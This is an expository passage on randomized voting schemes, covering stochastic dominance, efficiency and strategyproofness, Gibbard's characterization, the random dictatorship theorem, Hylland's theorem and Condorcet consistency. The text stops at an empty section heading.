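# Fairness, efficiency and strategyproofness in randomized voting: the impossibility theorems and the attempts to escape them

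## What is a randomized voting scheme, and what should it satisfy?

A randomized voting scheme turns a group's preferences into a probability for each possible outcome, and a random draw then picks one. The outcomes may be candidates for an office, restaurants for a dinner, or ways of dividing rooms among flatmates. Such schemes belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Researchers want a scheme to treat people equally, to avoid choosing an outcome when there is another that everyone prefers, and to give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. Much of the theory concerns how these aims conflict.

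The ancient Athenians selected officials by lot and, according to Brandt's *Rolling the Dice* (2017), widely regarded the practice as a principal characteristic of democracy.

### Why use chance at all

When two voters disagree about two alternatives, no deterministic rule, meaning one that names a single winner without a random draw, can ignore both who cast each ballot and what the alternatives are called. Suppose one voter prefers a, the other prefers b, and the rule picks a. If the voters exchange ballots, a rule that ignores who cast each ballot must still pick a, because the ballots are the same. But the exchange has the same effect as swapping the names a and b on both ballots, so a rule that ignores the names of the alternatives must now pick b. Choosing between a and b with a fair coin satisfies both requirements.

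*A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation* (Aziz, 2020) starts from this case and adds a version with objects, in which two people must share out one valuable item and one useless item. Whoever gets the useless item will envy the other, unless they draw lots or take turns. Familiar voting rules have the same difficulty. Plurality voting, where the alternative with the most first places wins, is deterministic except when there is a tie, which is usually broken by drawing lots.

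Strategic voting gives a second reason to use chance. Under the Borda count with four alternatives, each ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last. Suppose one voter prefers a, b, c, d in that order, and two others prefer c, b, d, a. If everyone votes honestly, c beats b by 7 points to 6. But if the first voter submits the false ranking b, a, d, c, then b beats c by 7 points to 6, and that voter gets their second choice instead of their third.

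*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) gives three reasons to worry about false ballots. They make it hard to tell which alternatives are good for the group. They also undermine a voting rule's proven virtues, since the proofs usually assume honest voters. Finally, working out which lie would help requires knowledge of other people's preferences, which only some voters have the resources to acquire.

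The Borda count is not an unlucky example. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved what is now the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, voters may submit any ranking, and every alternative wins for some combination of ballots. Then a deterministic rule under which no voter can ever gain by lying must be a dictatorship: it always picks the favourite of one fixed voter, whatever the others want. The only other way to rule out profitable lies is to exclude some alternatives in advance. (With two alternatives and an odd number of voters there is no such problem, since a simple majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie.)

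Randomization makes the theorem less restrictive. Under random dictatorship, the organizers draw one voter at random and adopt that voter's favourite. Nobody gains by lying, and no voter is chosen in advance to decide the result.

Aziz lists further advantages of randomization. Under a deterministic rule, a voter whose ballot cannot change the result has no strict incentive to take part, but a randomized scheme can provide one by letting each ballot shift the probabilities a little. Randomization can also improve the welfare that a rule guarantees when voters differ in how strongly they care about the outcome.

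A lottery that gives each alternative a probability equal to its share of the votes gives the minority a chance, but it lowers average satisfaction compared with majority rule and may produce an outcome that most voters oppose. Brandt works out an example with three voters, two of whom prefer a to b. The lottery picks a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. Each a-voter is then satisfied with probability 2/3 and the b-voter with probability 1/3, an average of 5/9. Majority rule picks a for certain, which satisfies two of the three voters, an average of 2/3.

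Many people also dislike leaving an important decision to chance. Aziz points out that the probabilities can instead be read as shares. A probability of 2/3 can stand for two thirds of a radio station's airtime, two thirds of a budget, or two out of every three meetings. The mathematics is the same, and most of the definitions below apply unchanged.

### Schemes, lotteries and rankings

Voters rank a finite set of alternatives. A lottery p assigns a probability p(x) to each alternative x, and the probabilities add up to 1. A preference profile lists one reported ranking for each voter. A social decision scheme, or scheme for short, is a function that assigns a lottery to every profile. A deterministic rule is a scheme whose lotteries each give probability 1 to a single alternative.

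Preferences are strict if the ranking has no ties, and weak if it may have ties. The distinction matters because some theorems hold for one kind and fail for the other, and in some applications ties are unavoidable. For example, when four flatmates divide four rooms, one each, the alternatives are the 24 possible divisions. Someone who cares only about their own room is indifferent among the six divisions that give them the same room, so their ranking of the divisions has ties even if their ranking of the rooms is strict.

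### When one lottery is better than another

Voters rank alternatives, but a scheme returns a lottery over them, so we need a way to compare lotteries using those rankings. The usual method is expected utility. A utility function u assigns a number to each alternative, and the value of a lottery p is the probability-weighted average of those numbers, u(p) = Σₓ p(x)u(x). The function fits a ranking if it assigns higher numbers to preferred alternatives and equal numbers to tied ones.

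Most of the literature works from voters' rankings of the alternatives rather than their utilities, and studies what holds for every utility function that fits those rankings. This is because people are often unsure of their own preferences over lotteries and know only how they rank the alternatives, as *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) observes.

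Lottery p stochastically dominates lottery q for a voter if, for every alternative x, p gives at least as much probability as q to the outcomes the voter likes at least as much as x. The dominance is strict if p gives more for some x. For a voter who ranks a first, b second and c last, we only need to compare the chance of getting a and the chance of getting a or b.

| Lottery | Chance of a | Chance of a or b |
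|---|---|---|
| a with probability 2/3, c with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| a, b and c with probability 1/3 each (the uniform lottery) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| b for certain | 0 | 1 |

The lottery on a and c strictly dominates the uniform lottery because its first number is higher and its second is equal. The uniform lottery and b for certain are incomparable, because the uniform lottery gives a higher chance of the favourite but also a risk of the worst outcome.

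Dominance of p over q means exactly that p has at least as high an expected utility as q for every utility function that fits the ranking. With three alternatives one can see why by rearranging the difference in expected utility:

u(p) − u(q) = (u(a) − u(b)) × (difference in the chance of a) + (u(b) − u(c)) × (difference in the chance of a or b)

Both utility gaps are positive for any utility function that fits the ranking, so if neither difference in chances is negative, the sum cannot be negative. If one of the differences is negative, a utility function that multiplies it by a large enough gap makes the sum negative. Brandl and colleagues prove the same equivalence for any number of alternatives.

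In the incomparable case, whether the voter prefers the uniform lottery to b depends on how much they like b. If a has utility 1 and c has utility 0, the lottery has expected utility (1 + u(b))/3, which exceeds u(b) exactly when u(b) is below one half. Two voters with the same ballot can therefore disagree, since one who finds b nearly as bad as c will prefer the lottery and one who finds b nearly as good as a will prefer b.

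Lotteries can also be compared in other ways, for instance by which of the two is more likely to yield the better outcome. By that test, the lottery on a and c beats getting b for certain, because it yields something better two times out of three. This test can compare any two lotteries, but it can produce cycles, with p preferred to q, q to r and r to p. Stochastic dominance never produces cycles, and it remains the standard.

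### Efficiency

Ex post efficiency is the weakest of the three common efficiency conditions and depends only on which alternatives the scheme might select. An alternative x Pareto-dominates y if every voter likes x at least as much as y and some voter likes x more. A scheme is ex post efficient if it never gives positive probability to a Pareto-dominated alternative.

A lottery is ex ante efficient if no other lottery stochastically dominates it weakly for every voter and strictly for at least one. This property is also called ordinal efficiency or SD-efficiency. It implies ex post efficiency, because moving probability from a Pareto-dominated alternative to one that dominates it helps at least one voter and hurts none.

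The converse fails. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example with four voters and four alternatives:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and c tied, then b, then d |
| 2 | b and d tied, then a, then c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

No alternative here Pareto-dominates another, so the uniform lottery over all four is ex post efficient. But every voter strictly prefers an even lottery on a and b, whatever their utilities. For voter 3, for example, the chance of the first choice rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the chance of the last choice falls from 1/4 to zero, and the chance of a or d stays at 1/2.

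The example also shows that randomizing over efficient outcomes, as a designer might do to restore fairness, can produce an inefficient lottery. Choosing c for certain is ex ante efficient in this profile, and so is choosing d for certain. A coin toss between c and d is not, because all four voters prefer the even lottery on a and b. Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015), in *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions*, show that whether a lottery is ex ante efficient depends only on which alternatives have positive probability.

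Cardinal efficiency is the strongest of the three and uses the voters' actual utility functions. A lottery is cardinally efficient if no other lottery raises someone's expected utility without lowering anyone else's. Cardinal efficiency implies ex ante efficiency, because a lottery that is better by stochastic dominance is better for all utility functions that fit the rankings, including the actual ones.

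The reverse implication fails even with two voters. Suppose one ranks a, b, c and the other ranks c, b, a. No lottery improves on a coin toss between a and c by stochastic dominance for both voters. But if both value their favourite at 1, their last choice at 0 and b at 0.9, then choosing b for certain gives each of them 0.9, while the coin toss gives an expected value of 0.5. We can't tell this from the rankings alone, because if both valued b at 0.1, the coin toss would be better for both.

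As a partial converse, every ex ante efficient lottery maximizes the sum of expected utilities for some utility functions consistent with the rankings. McLennan proved this for the assignment of objects in 2002, Carroll extended it to social choice in general in 2010, and Aziz and colleagues derive it from a broader theorem. So an ex ante efficient lottery is one that could be cardinally efficient, given the rankings on the ballots.

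### Strategyproofness

A scheme is strategyproof if voters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. Because some lotteries are incomparable, "gain" has more than one meaning.

Strong strategyproofness requires that the lottery from an honest ballot stochastically dominate every lottery the voter could get by casting a different ballot, holding the other ballots fixed. Lying then cannot raise the voter's expected utility under any utility function that fits their true ranking. Gibbard used this condition when he turned to randomized rules in 1977. Weak strategyproofness requires only that no lie produce a lottery that strictly dominates the honest one. Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler introduced this weaker version in 1986, and Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin later popularized it in work on assigning objects.

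The two conditions differ only in how they treat incomparable lotteries. Suppose our voter who ranks a, b, c gets b for certain by voting honestly and the uniform lottery by telling some lie. A strongly strategyproof scheme cannot allow this, because the lie raises expected utility from 0.2 to 0.4 if u(b) = 0.2. A weakly strategyproof scheme can allow it, because the same lie lowers expected utility from 0.8 to 0.6 if u(b) = 0.8. Both conditions would forbid a scheme in which the honest ballot led to the uniform lottery and the lie led to the lottery on a and c from the first table.

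The choice between the strong and weak versions is debatable. Brandt objects that a scheme may fail the strong version because of a single contrived and very unlikely utility function. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, add that the strong version leads mainly to negative results. But a real voter has only one utility function, so under a scheme that is only weakly strategyproof, the voter with u(b) = 0.2 has a good reason to lie. The weak version is therefore most informative in impossibility theorems, because under a scheme that fails it, some voter has a lie that benefits them whatever their utilities are.

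### Fairness, before and after the draw

The mildest fairness conditions require that the names of voters and alternatives not matter. A scheme is anonymous if redistributing the same ballots among the voters leaves the lottery unchanged. It is neutral if renaming the alternatives on every ballot renames them in the lottery and changes nothing else. When two voters disagree over two alternatives, these conditions together require a fair coin flip. In general they require very little, since a scheme that ignores the ballots and gives every alternative the same probability satisfies both.

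More demanding conditions compare what people receive, and they matter mainly when an outcome gives different things to different people. Equal treatment of equals requires that people who report the same preferences face the same probabilities. This holds trivially in a vote on one common outcome, since everyone faces the same lottery. When rooms are being assigned, the condition does restrict the scheme, but only weakly. Two flatmates who both rank room a first but disagree about the other rooms don't count as equals, so a scheme can satisfy the condition and still give room a to the same flatmate every time.

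Envy-freeness does prevent this, by requiring that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. A person's share in a lottery is their chances of receiving each object. Because some lotteries can't be compared, there are again two versions. The strong version requires that, for each person, their own share stochastically dominate everyone else's, while the weak version requires only that no other share strictly dominate their own. With strict rankings of the objects, strong envy-freeness implies equal treatment of equals.

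A guaranteed share sets a minimum for what each person gets, without comparing people. *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014), a working paper on the assignment of objects, lists one such minimum as a criterion separate from both kinds of envy-freeness. It requires that everyone do at least as well as they would with an equal chance of every object. These conditions cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest, but when n people receive one each of n objects, strong envy-freeness implies the guarantee. A person who finds their own share at least as good as every other share also finds it at least as good as the average share, which is an equal chance of every object.

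In voting, there are no separate shares to envy, so the guarantee must be required separately. If 51 of 100 voters want a and 49 want b, majority rule always picks a. It is anonymous and neutral, but it leaves 49 people with nothing. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) considers the idea that each of n people may dictate the outcome 1/n of the time, so b would be chosen 49% of the time here. Brandt mentions a much weaker guarantee, under which every voter has a positive probability of getting an outcome they do not rank last.

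All of this concerns fairness ex ante, before the draw. Fairness ex post concerns the outcome that occurs. The coin toss between two opposed voters is fair ex ante, but afterwards one of them has everything and the other nothing. If a and b take turns instead, the result is also fair ex post, because each voter receives half.

With objects, the same chances can also lead to quite different realized outcomes. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, give a case with four people and four houses. Persons 1 and 2 rank the houses a, b, c, d, and persons 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. Two lotteries each toss a coin between two assignments:

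| | Heads: houses of persons 1, 2, 3, 4 | Tails: houses of persons 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | a, b, d, c | c, d, b, a |
| Second lottery | a, d, b, c | c, b, d, a |

Each person has the same chances in both lotteries. Person 1, for example, gets a or c with probability one half each. The first lottery is ex post efficient, but under the second, persons 2 and 4 would want to swap houses whichever way the coin lands. Each person's chances don't determine which overall assignments can be drawn, so designers have some room to look for lotteries whose realized outcomes are also fair.

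### Majority winners and even chances

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a pairwise majority vote. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Then a is the Condorcet winner because it beats both b and c by three votes to two, although the Borda count would elect b. A Condorcet winner may not exist. If three voters respectively rank a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. A scheme is Condorcet-consistent if it gives the Condorcet winner probability 1 whenever there is one.

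An even-chance scheme always selects a set of alternatives and gives each of them the same probability. Brandt and Lederer note that such lotteries are easy to understand, and that uneven ones may be hard to carry out in practice. Random dictatorship with equal chances for all voters is not an even-chance scheme, since in the five-voter example it chooses a with probability 3/5 and b with probability 2/5.

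The Condorcet rule is an even-chance scheme that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every alternative the same probability. It is anonymous, neutral and Condorcet-consistent, but it fails ex post efficiency. If we add a fourth alternative d to the three-voter cycle and every voter ranks it last, there is still no Condorcet winner, so the rule gives d a probability of one quarter.

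## Which schemes can no voter ever manipulate?

Under a strongly strategyproof scheme, no voter can gain by lying, whatever their utilities. Random dictatorship has this property, but so do other schemes. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out what all of them look like when preferences are strict. He begins with three examples:

- Use random dictatorship, by drawing one ballot from a hat.
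- Draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them, using the rankings on the ballots.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use.

A voter cannot gain by lying when the vote is between two alternatives drawn at random. A false ranking matters only if the voter has put the drawn pair in the wrong order, and then it can only help the alternative they like less.

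Gibbard calls all three schemes unattractive. He proved that every strongly strategyproof scheme is a combination of parts much like the ones above, so no such scheme can identify a few good alternatives in some sensible way and then choose among them by chance.

### What a single swap may do

Suppose a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives on their ballot, moving y from just below x to just above it. Gibbard places two conditions on how the lottery may change.

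- A scheme is localized if the swap changes no probabilities except those of x and y. The total is always 1, so whatever y gains, x loses.
- A scheme is nonperverse if the swap never lowers the probability of y. Researchers now usually call this monotonicity.

A scheme is strongly strategyproof exactly when it meets both conditions. To see why strong strategyproofness requires them, note that the alternatives the voter ranks above x form a group at the top of the ballot both before and after the swap. A voter whose true ranking is the original must not be able to raise the group's total probability by swapping, and a voter whose true ranking is the swapped one must not be able to raise it by swapping back, so the total must stay the same.

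The same argument applies to every top group that contains both x and y or neither of them. Each other alternative is the only difference between two such groups, so its probability cannot change either. The one remaining group ends with x. For that group, strategyproofness requires only that the swap not raise the total probability, so x cannot gain probability and y cannot lose any.

For the converse, suppose that a scheme meets both conditions and that a voter whose true ranking is a, b, c wants to submit c, b, a. The voter can get there one swap at a time:

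a, b, c → a, c, b → c, a, b → c, b, a

A voter can turn their true ranking into any false one by lifting alternatives one place at a time, first the alternative that the false ranking puts first, then the one it puts second, and so on. Each step lifts an alternative past one that the voter truly prefers to it. If the step changes the lottery, it moves probability from the better of the two to the worse, so no step, and therefore no lie, can raise the voter's expected utility.

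The Condorcet rule is not localized. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. There is no Condorcet winner, so each alternative has probability 1/3. If the first voter swaps a and b, then b beats both of the others and wins for certain. The probability of c drops from 1/3 to zero, although no voter changed c's position. The first voter gains from the swap if they find b nearly as good as a.

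### Unilaterals and duples

A scheme is unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the lottery, and a duple if only two fixed alternatives can ever win. By Gibbard's main theorem, a scheme is strongly strategyproof if and only if it is a probability mixture of localized and nonperverse schemes, each of which is unilateral or a duple. A probability mixture chooses one of its component schemes at random, with fixed probabilities.

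A dictatorship is unilateral, and so is a scheme that always tosses a coin between voter 3's two favourites. A majority vote between a and b, with every other alternative excluded, is a duple, as is a scheme that chooses a unless everyone prefers b. The component schemes must still satisfy the two swap conditions, because a unilateral scheme can be manipulable. For example, a scheme that always picks voter 3's last choice is unilateral but gives voter 3 a reason to lie.

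A mixture of strongly strategyproof schemes is also strongly strategyproof. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023) point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that any lie raising a voter's expected utility under the mixture would also raise it under at least one of the schemes in it.

More surprisingly, no other scheme is strategyproof. The proof uses the fact that when two voters swap different pairs, neither swap changes the effect of the other. Suppose voter 1 lifts y past x, and voter 2 swaps some other pair. At least one of x and y, say y, is not in voter 2's pair. Because the scheme is localized, voter 2's swap does not change y's probability, whether or not voter 1 has already moved. So the amount of probability that voter 1's swap shifts from x to y does not depend on voter 2's swap. It can depend only on voter 1's own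 ballot and on how the other voters rank x against y.

Gibbard then shows that these two influences add together. One depends only on voter 1's ballot, as in a unilateral scheme, and the other depends only on how voters rank x against y, as in a duple. To separate them, he takes the smallest effect that each voter's swaps can have across all possible ballots of the others. These minimum effects form one unilateral scheme per voter. After he subtracts them, the remaining influence splits into separate contests between pairs of alternatives.

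The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem follows as a special case. If a strategyproof rule always gives a single alternative probability 1, every part of the mixture must choose that alternative, so each part is identical to the whole rule. The rule is therefore unilateral or a duple. If it is unilateral, it always chooses its one influential voter's favorite among the alternatives that can win.

Gibbard considered any mixture of unilaterals and duples "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". He did not think allowing ties on the ballot would help, because a strategyproof scheme would still have to match such a mixture whenever nobody reported a tie. His sequel, *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), extended the analysis beyond ranked ballots to procedures in which each person chooses from any finite list of strategies.

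### The fair members of the family

Many of these mixtures are unfair, since a unilateral scheme favours one voter and a duple favours two alternatives. Barberà (1979), in *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework*, identified the ones that are anonymous and neutral. They are the mixtures of schemes based on positions in the ranking and schemes based on pairwise majorities, which correspond to two old traditions in voting.

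A point voting scheme draws a ballot at random and elects the alternative in a randomly chosen position on it, with fixed probabilities that never increase from the top of the ballot to the bottom. Formally, there are numbers a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₘ ≥ 0 that add up to 1/n, where m is the number of alternatives and n the number of voters. An alternative's probability of winning is the sum of a₁ for each voter who ranks it first, a₂ for each voter who ranks it second, and so on. Gibbard quotes a 1973 proposal of this type by Richard Zeckhauser, in which each voter puts several tickets in the drum for their first choice, fewer for their second and fewer still for their third.

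A supporting size scheme draws a pair of alternatives at random and chooses between them based only on how many voters prefer each one. If k of the n voters prefer x to y, this pair adds bₖ to x's probability of winning, where bₖ never falls as k grows. The sum bₖ + bₙ₋ₖ equals 2/(m(m − 1)), the probability of drawing that pair from the m alternatives.

The earlier five-voter example, in which three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, shows how much members of this family can differ.

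| Scheme | How to run it | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random dictatorship | Draw a ballot and take its first choice | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Randomized Borda rule | Draw a pair and a ballot, and take whichever of the pair the ballot ranks higher | 6/15 | 7/15 | 2/15 |
| Randomized Copeland rule | Draw a pair and take the majority's choice | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Uniform random dictatorship is a point voting scheme. The randomized Copeland rule, which chooses each alternative with probability proportional to the number of pairwise contests it wins, counting ties as half, is a supporting size scheme. The randomized Borda rule, which uses probabilities proportional to Borda scores, is both. With three alternatives, for example, one can run it by drawing a ballot at random and taking its first choice with probability 2/3 and its second with probability 1/3. According to Brandt and colleagues,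 later authors who apparently did not know Barberà's work rediscovered the randomized Borda and Copeland rules several times.

The Borda and Copeland versions can both pick an alternative even when every voter prefers the same other one. All five voters here prefer b to c, yet the randomized Borda rule picks c two times in fifteen. The randomized Copeland rule never picks c in this example, but it does no better in general. If everyone agrees on the best of ten alternatives, only 9 of the 45 pairs contain it, so it wins one time in five under either rule.

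### The random dictatorship theorem

Requiring ex post efficiency rules out almost all of Gibbard's family. With at least three alternatives and strict preferences, only random dictatorships are both strongly strategyproof and ex post efficient. Gibbard credits this result to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, and it follows from the decomposition in two short steps.

Suppose first that the mixture includes a duple on x and y. Since there are at least three alternatives, there is some other alternative z, and it could happen that every voter prefers z to both x and y. Ex post efficiency then requires that x and y have no chance of winning. But whenever the draw selects the duple, one of them wins. So the mixture cannot contain a duple. (With only two alternatives this argument has no z to work with, and simple majority rule, which is a duple, survives.)

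Now suppose that a unilateral part, which depends only on voter 1's ballot, sometimes selects y although voter 1 prefers x. If the other ballots change so that everybody prefers x to y, this part still gives y a positive probability. But x now Pareto-dominates y, so this again contradicts ex post efficiency. The part must therefore be a dictatorship, in which voter 1's first choice always wins regardless of how voter 1 ranks the other alternatives.

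The argument still works if ex post efficiency is weakened to unanimity, which requires that an alternative win for certain whenever every voter ranks it first. A duple on x and y violates unanimity when everyone's favourite is z, and a unilateral part violates it unless it always picks the first choice of the voter who controls it. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) states the result with unanimity in place of ex post efficiency. The theorem is hard to escape by dropping unanimity, since few people would accept a voting rule that can reject an alternative that every voter ranks first.

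Tolerating a little inefficiency does not allow strongly strategyproof schemes that are much different from random dictatorships. One can mix a random dictatorship with a little of some other strongly strategyproof scheme, which gives dominated alternatives a small chance. But Brandt and colleagues proved that if a strongly strategyproof scheme for m alternatives never gives a dominated one a probability above (1 − ε)/m, then a random dictatorship makes up at least a share ε of the scheme. With ten alternatives and a cap of 1% on each dominated one, that share is at least 90%. A scheme with no random dictatorship in it does no better in the worst case than a uniform lottery over all the alternatives.

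A weaker form of strategyproofness assumes that voters are uncertain about each other's ballots. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) requires only that voters not gain by lying when they believe the other ballots are independent draws from a common distribution, whatever that distribution is. Even then, any anonymous rule for three or more candidates that satisfies a very weak form of unanimity to within an error of ε must be within a constant multiple of ε of random dictatorship.

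### What the uniform version achieves

Random dictatorships may give voters unequal weights, and an ordinary dictatorship gives one voter all the weight. An anonymous random dictatorship must give each of the n voters weight 1/n. Uniform random dictatorship is therefore the only anonymous scheme that is strongly strategyproof and ex post efficient for strict preferences. When voters may report ties, the usual extension is random serial dictatorship, which puts the voters in random order and lets each in turn narrow the remaining alternatives to their favorites.

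For strict preferences, the uniform version is even ex ante efficient. Brandl and colleagues note that this holds for any lottery that gives positive probability only to alternatives that some voter ranks first. If every voter finds a second lottery at least as good by stochastic dominance, it must give each voter's favourite at least as much probability as the first lottery does. But the favourites already share all the probability in the first lottery, so none can gain unless another loses, and the two lotteries must be the same.

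Uniform random dictatorship can be worse for every voter, in expectation, than choosing a compromise. Suppose that 50 voters rank a, c, b and the other 50 rank b, c, a. The scheme picks a or b with equal probability and never picks c. If every voter values their first choice at 1, c at 0.9 and their last choice at 0, this lottery has an expected value of 0.5 for each of them, whereas c would be worth 0.9.

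As in the earlier example with two voters, the coin toss is ex ante efficient but not cardinally efficient.

Gibbard proved that any random dictatorship in which at least two voters have positive weight can produce a lottery that every voter likes less than some other available outcome. Suppose one voter has weight 0.3 and ranks x, y, z, while everyone else ranks z, y, x. The scheme picks x with probability 0.3 and z with probability 0.7. If all voters value their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, and the lone voter values y at 0.4 while the others value it at 0.8, then they all prefer getting y for certain. Such utilities exist for any weight strictly between 0 and 1. Cardinal efficiency, which Gibbard calls ex ante Pareto optimality, therefore leaves only schemes in which a single voter has all the weight.

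### Asking voters for their utilities

The obvious remedy is to ask voters how much they like each alternative. The scheme could then choose c if voters valued it at 0.9 and toss the coin if they valued it at 0.1. The economist Aanund Hylland studied such schemes in his doctoral dissertation, in a part that Dutta and his co-authors describe as important and "regrettably unpublished". A scheme of this kind maps reported utility functions to lotteries, and it is strategyproof if no voter can raise their true expected utility by misreporting their utility function.

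Hylland (1980), in *Strategy proofness of voting procedures with lotteries as outcomes...*, proved that a strategyproof scheme that collects utilities must be a random dictatorship if it is ex post efficient, and an ordinary dictatorship if it is cardinally efficient, again assuming at least three alternatives. In both cases, the scheme can use only voters' first choices and must ignore the rest of the utility information. Brandt (2026), in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility*, notes that both halves of the theorem remain true when no voter is ever indifferent between two alternatives.

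The proof is harder than Gibbard's because the swap conditions no longer apply. Dutta and colleagues explain that a change in one voter's utility for a single alternative could in principle affect the probability of every alternative. Their simpler proof assumes only unanimity and starts with two voters.

Suppose voter 1's favourite is a and voter 2's favourite is b, but voter 2 finds a almost as good. Voter 2 could get a for certain by claiming it as their favourite, since the choice would then be unanimous. To prevent this, the lottery that results from honest voting must be worth almost as much to voter 2 as a itself, so nearly all the probability has to fall on a and b. How it divides between them cannot depend on the rest of voter 1's report, because otherwise voter 1 would submit whichever report gave the larger share to a. Dutta and colleagues show that the division is the same for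 every pair of favourites, with voter 1's favourite getting a fixed share λ and voter 2's getting 1 − λ.

We still have to show that a compromise alternative cannot receive any probability. For simplicity, suppose there are only three alternatives, a, b and c. Voter 1 likes a best, voter 2 likes b best, and both like c almost as much as their favourite. Let p(a), p(b) and p(c) be the probabilities the scheme assigns to the three alternatives.

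Now replace voter 1 with someone whose favourite is c, who likes a almost as much and who finds b worthless. If this new voter is honest, the shares above apply, so c gets about λ and b gets about 1 − λ. By copying the old voter's report, the new voter could avoid b with probability 1 − p(b). For honesty to be the best policy, 1 − p(b) can be at most λ. The mirror-image argument for voter 2 shows that 1 − p(a) can be at most 1 − λ. Adding the two inequalities gives

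2 − p(a) − p(b) ≤ 1,

so p(a) and p(b) already add up to 1, and p(c) must be zero. In other words, if the scheme gave the compromise any chance, then people who really did have c as their favourite would sometimes do better by hiding it.

The proof extends step by step to more voters by treating two of them as one. The dictatorship half of Hylland's theorem then follows from Gibbard's example with weights 0.3 and 0.7, since any random dictatorship that splits the weight among voters is cardinally inefficient for some utilities.

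Dutta and colleagues found a small gap in the theorem. Schemes other than random dictatorships can be strategyproof and unanimous if voters cannot perceive very small differences in utility, so that any two alternatives they value differently must differ by at least some minimum amount. But as that minimum shrinks towards zero, any limit these schemes approach is a random dictatorship.

### Objections and replies

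The most common complaint about random dictatorship is that it leaves too much to chance. Lederer points out that it needs a random draw whenever two voters disagree about the best alternative. Even if 99 out of 100 voters want *a*, the result is uncertain. In *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, Barberà (1977) showed that a unanimous mechanism that limits the role of chance in his sense is either manipulable or dictatorial, so trimming the randomness in such lopsided cases does not work. Lederer interprets Gibbard's theorem to mean that uniform random dictatorship is the most decisive scheme that is both fair and strongly strategyproof.

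Under random dictatorship, an alternative that two voters in a hundred rank first and everyone else ranks last will win one time in fifty. Switching to another strongly strategyproof scheme would not remove the risk of such fringe winners. Lederer cites a 2002 result by Jean-Pierre Benoît, which implies that every such scheme can sometimes select an alternative that all voters but one rank last.

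Random dictatorship can also miss compromises, because it never picks an alternative that nobody ranks first. Dutta and colleagues describe an extreme case with 1,000 voters and 1,001 alternatives, in which each voter has a different favourite and all of them rank the remaining alternative second. That shared second choice beats any other alternative by 999 votes to 1 in a head-to-head vote, but random dictatorship gives it no chance and instead picks an outcome that only one voter ranks first.

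Defenders of random dictatorship think Gibbard judged it too harshly. Brandt and colleagues call the random dictatorship theorem much more positive than its deterministic counterpart. A fixed dictator is unacceptable in most settings, but picking the dictator uniformly at random gives everyone the same power, and people already use this method to allocate private goods. Brandt adds that it avoids the "tyranny of the majority" by giving minorities a chance.

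Random dictatorship not only avoids punishing sincere voters but also rewards them. In *Fully Sincere Voting*, Wolitzky looks for rules that never encourage people to vote for a less-preferred alternative over a more-preferred one, and that give them a reason to vote for an alternative exactly when they prefer it to what would happen if they abstained. Among rules that depend only on vote totals, only mixtures of a lottery in which each alternative's probability equals its share of the vote and a rule that ignores preferences meet both conditions. If everyone votes for their favourite, this lottery is uniform random dictatorship.

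The objections to chance and fringe winners are much weaker when the probabilities represent shares of time or money. Giving 2% of a radio station's airtime to a genre that 2% of listeners prefer is little cause for concern, and it involves no chance. Brandt similarly argues that a majority may strongly oppose the outcome of a draw, but that this problem does not arise when each alternative gets a share.

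However, sharing still misses the compromise. If our two groups of 50 alternate between a and b, each voter averages 0.5, when c would have given them 0.9 every time. By Hylland's theorem, any scheme that gives c a chance of winning in this case must either reward some voters for lying or sometimes fail to choose an alternative that everyone ranks first.

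## How often can a strategyproof scheme pick the majority's choice?

Random dictatorship can give a Condorcet winner no chance of winning, as in the earlier example with 1,000 voters and 1,001 alternatives. No strongly strategyproof scheme can elect a Condorcet winner with certainty whenever one exists. Brandt and colleagues prove this for three voters and three alternatives using only two profiles.

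| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a Condorcet winner | a, c, b | b, c, a | c, a, b |
| With a majority cycle | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, a, b |

In the top row, c beats each rival by two votes to one, so it would have to win for certain. The bottom row has no Condorcet winner, but some alternative must have a positive probability. Suppose a does. Then voter 1, if their true ranking is a, c, b, can report a, b, c instead and gain a chance of getting their favourite. If b or c has the positive probability, the same argument works for voter 2 or voter 3.

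Brandt and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement. They call a scheme α-Condorcet-consistent if it chooses the Condorcet winner, whenever there is one, with probability at least α. They still require strong strategyproofness and assume strict preferences, and they look for the largest possible α.

### Twice as good as a random pick

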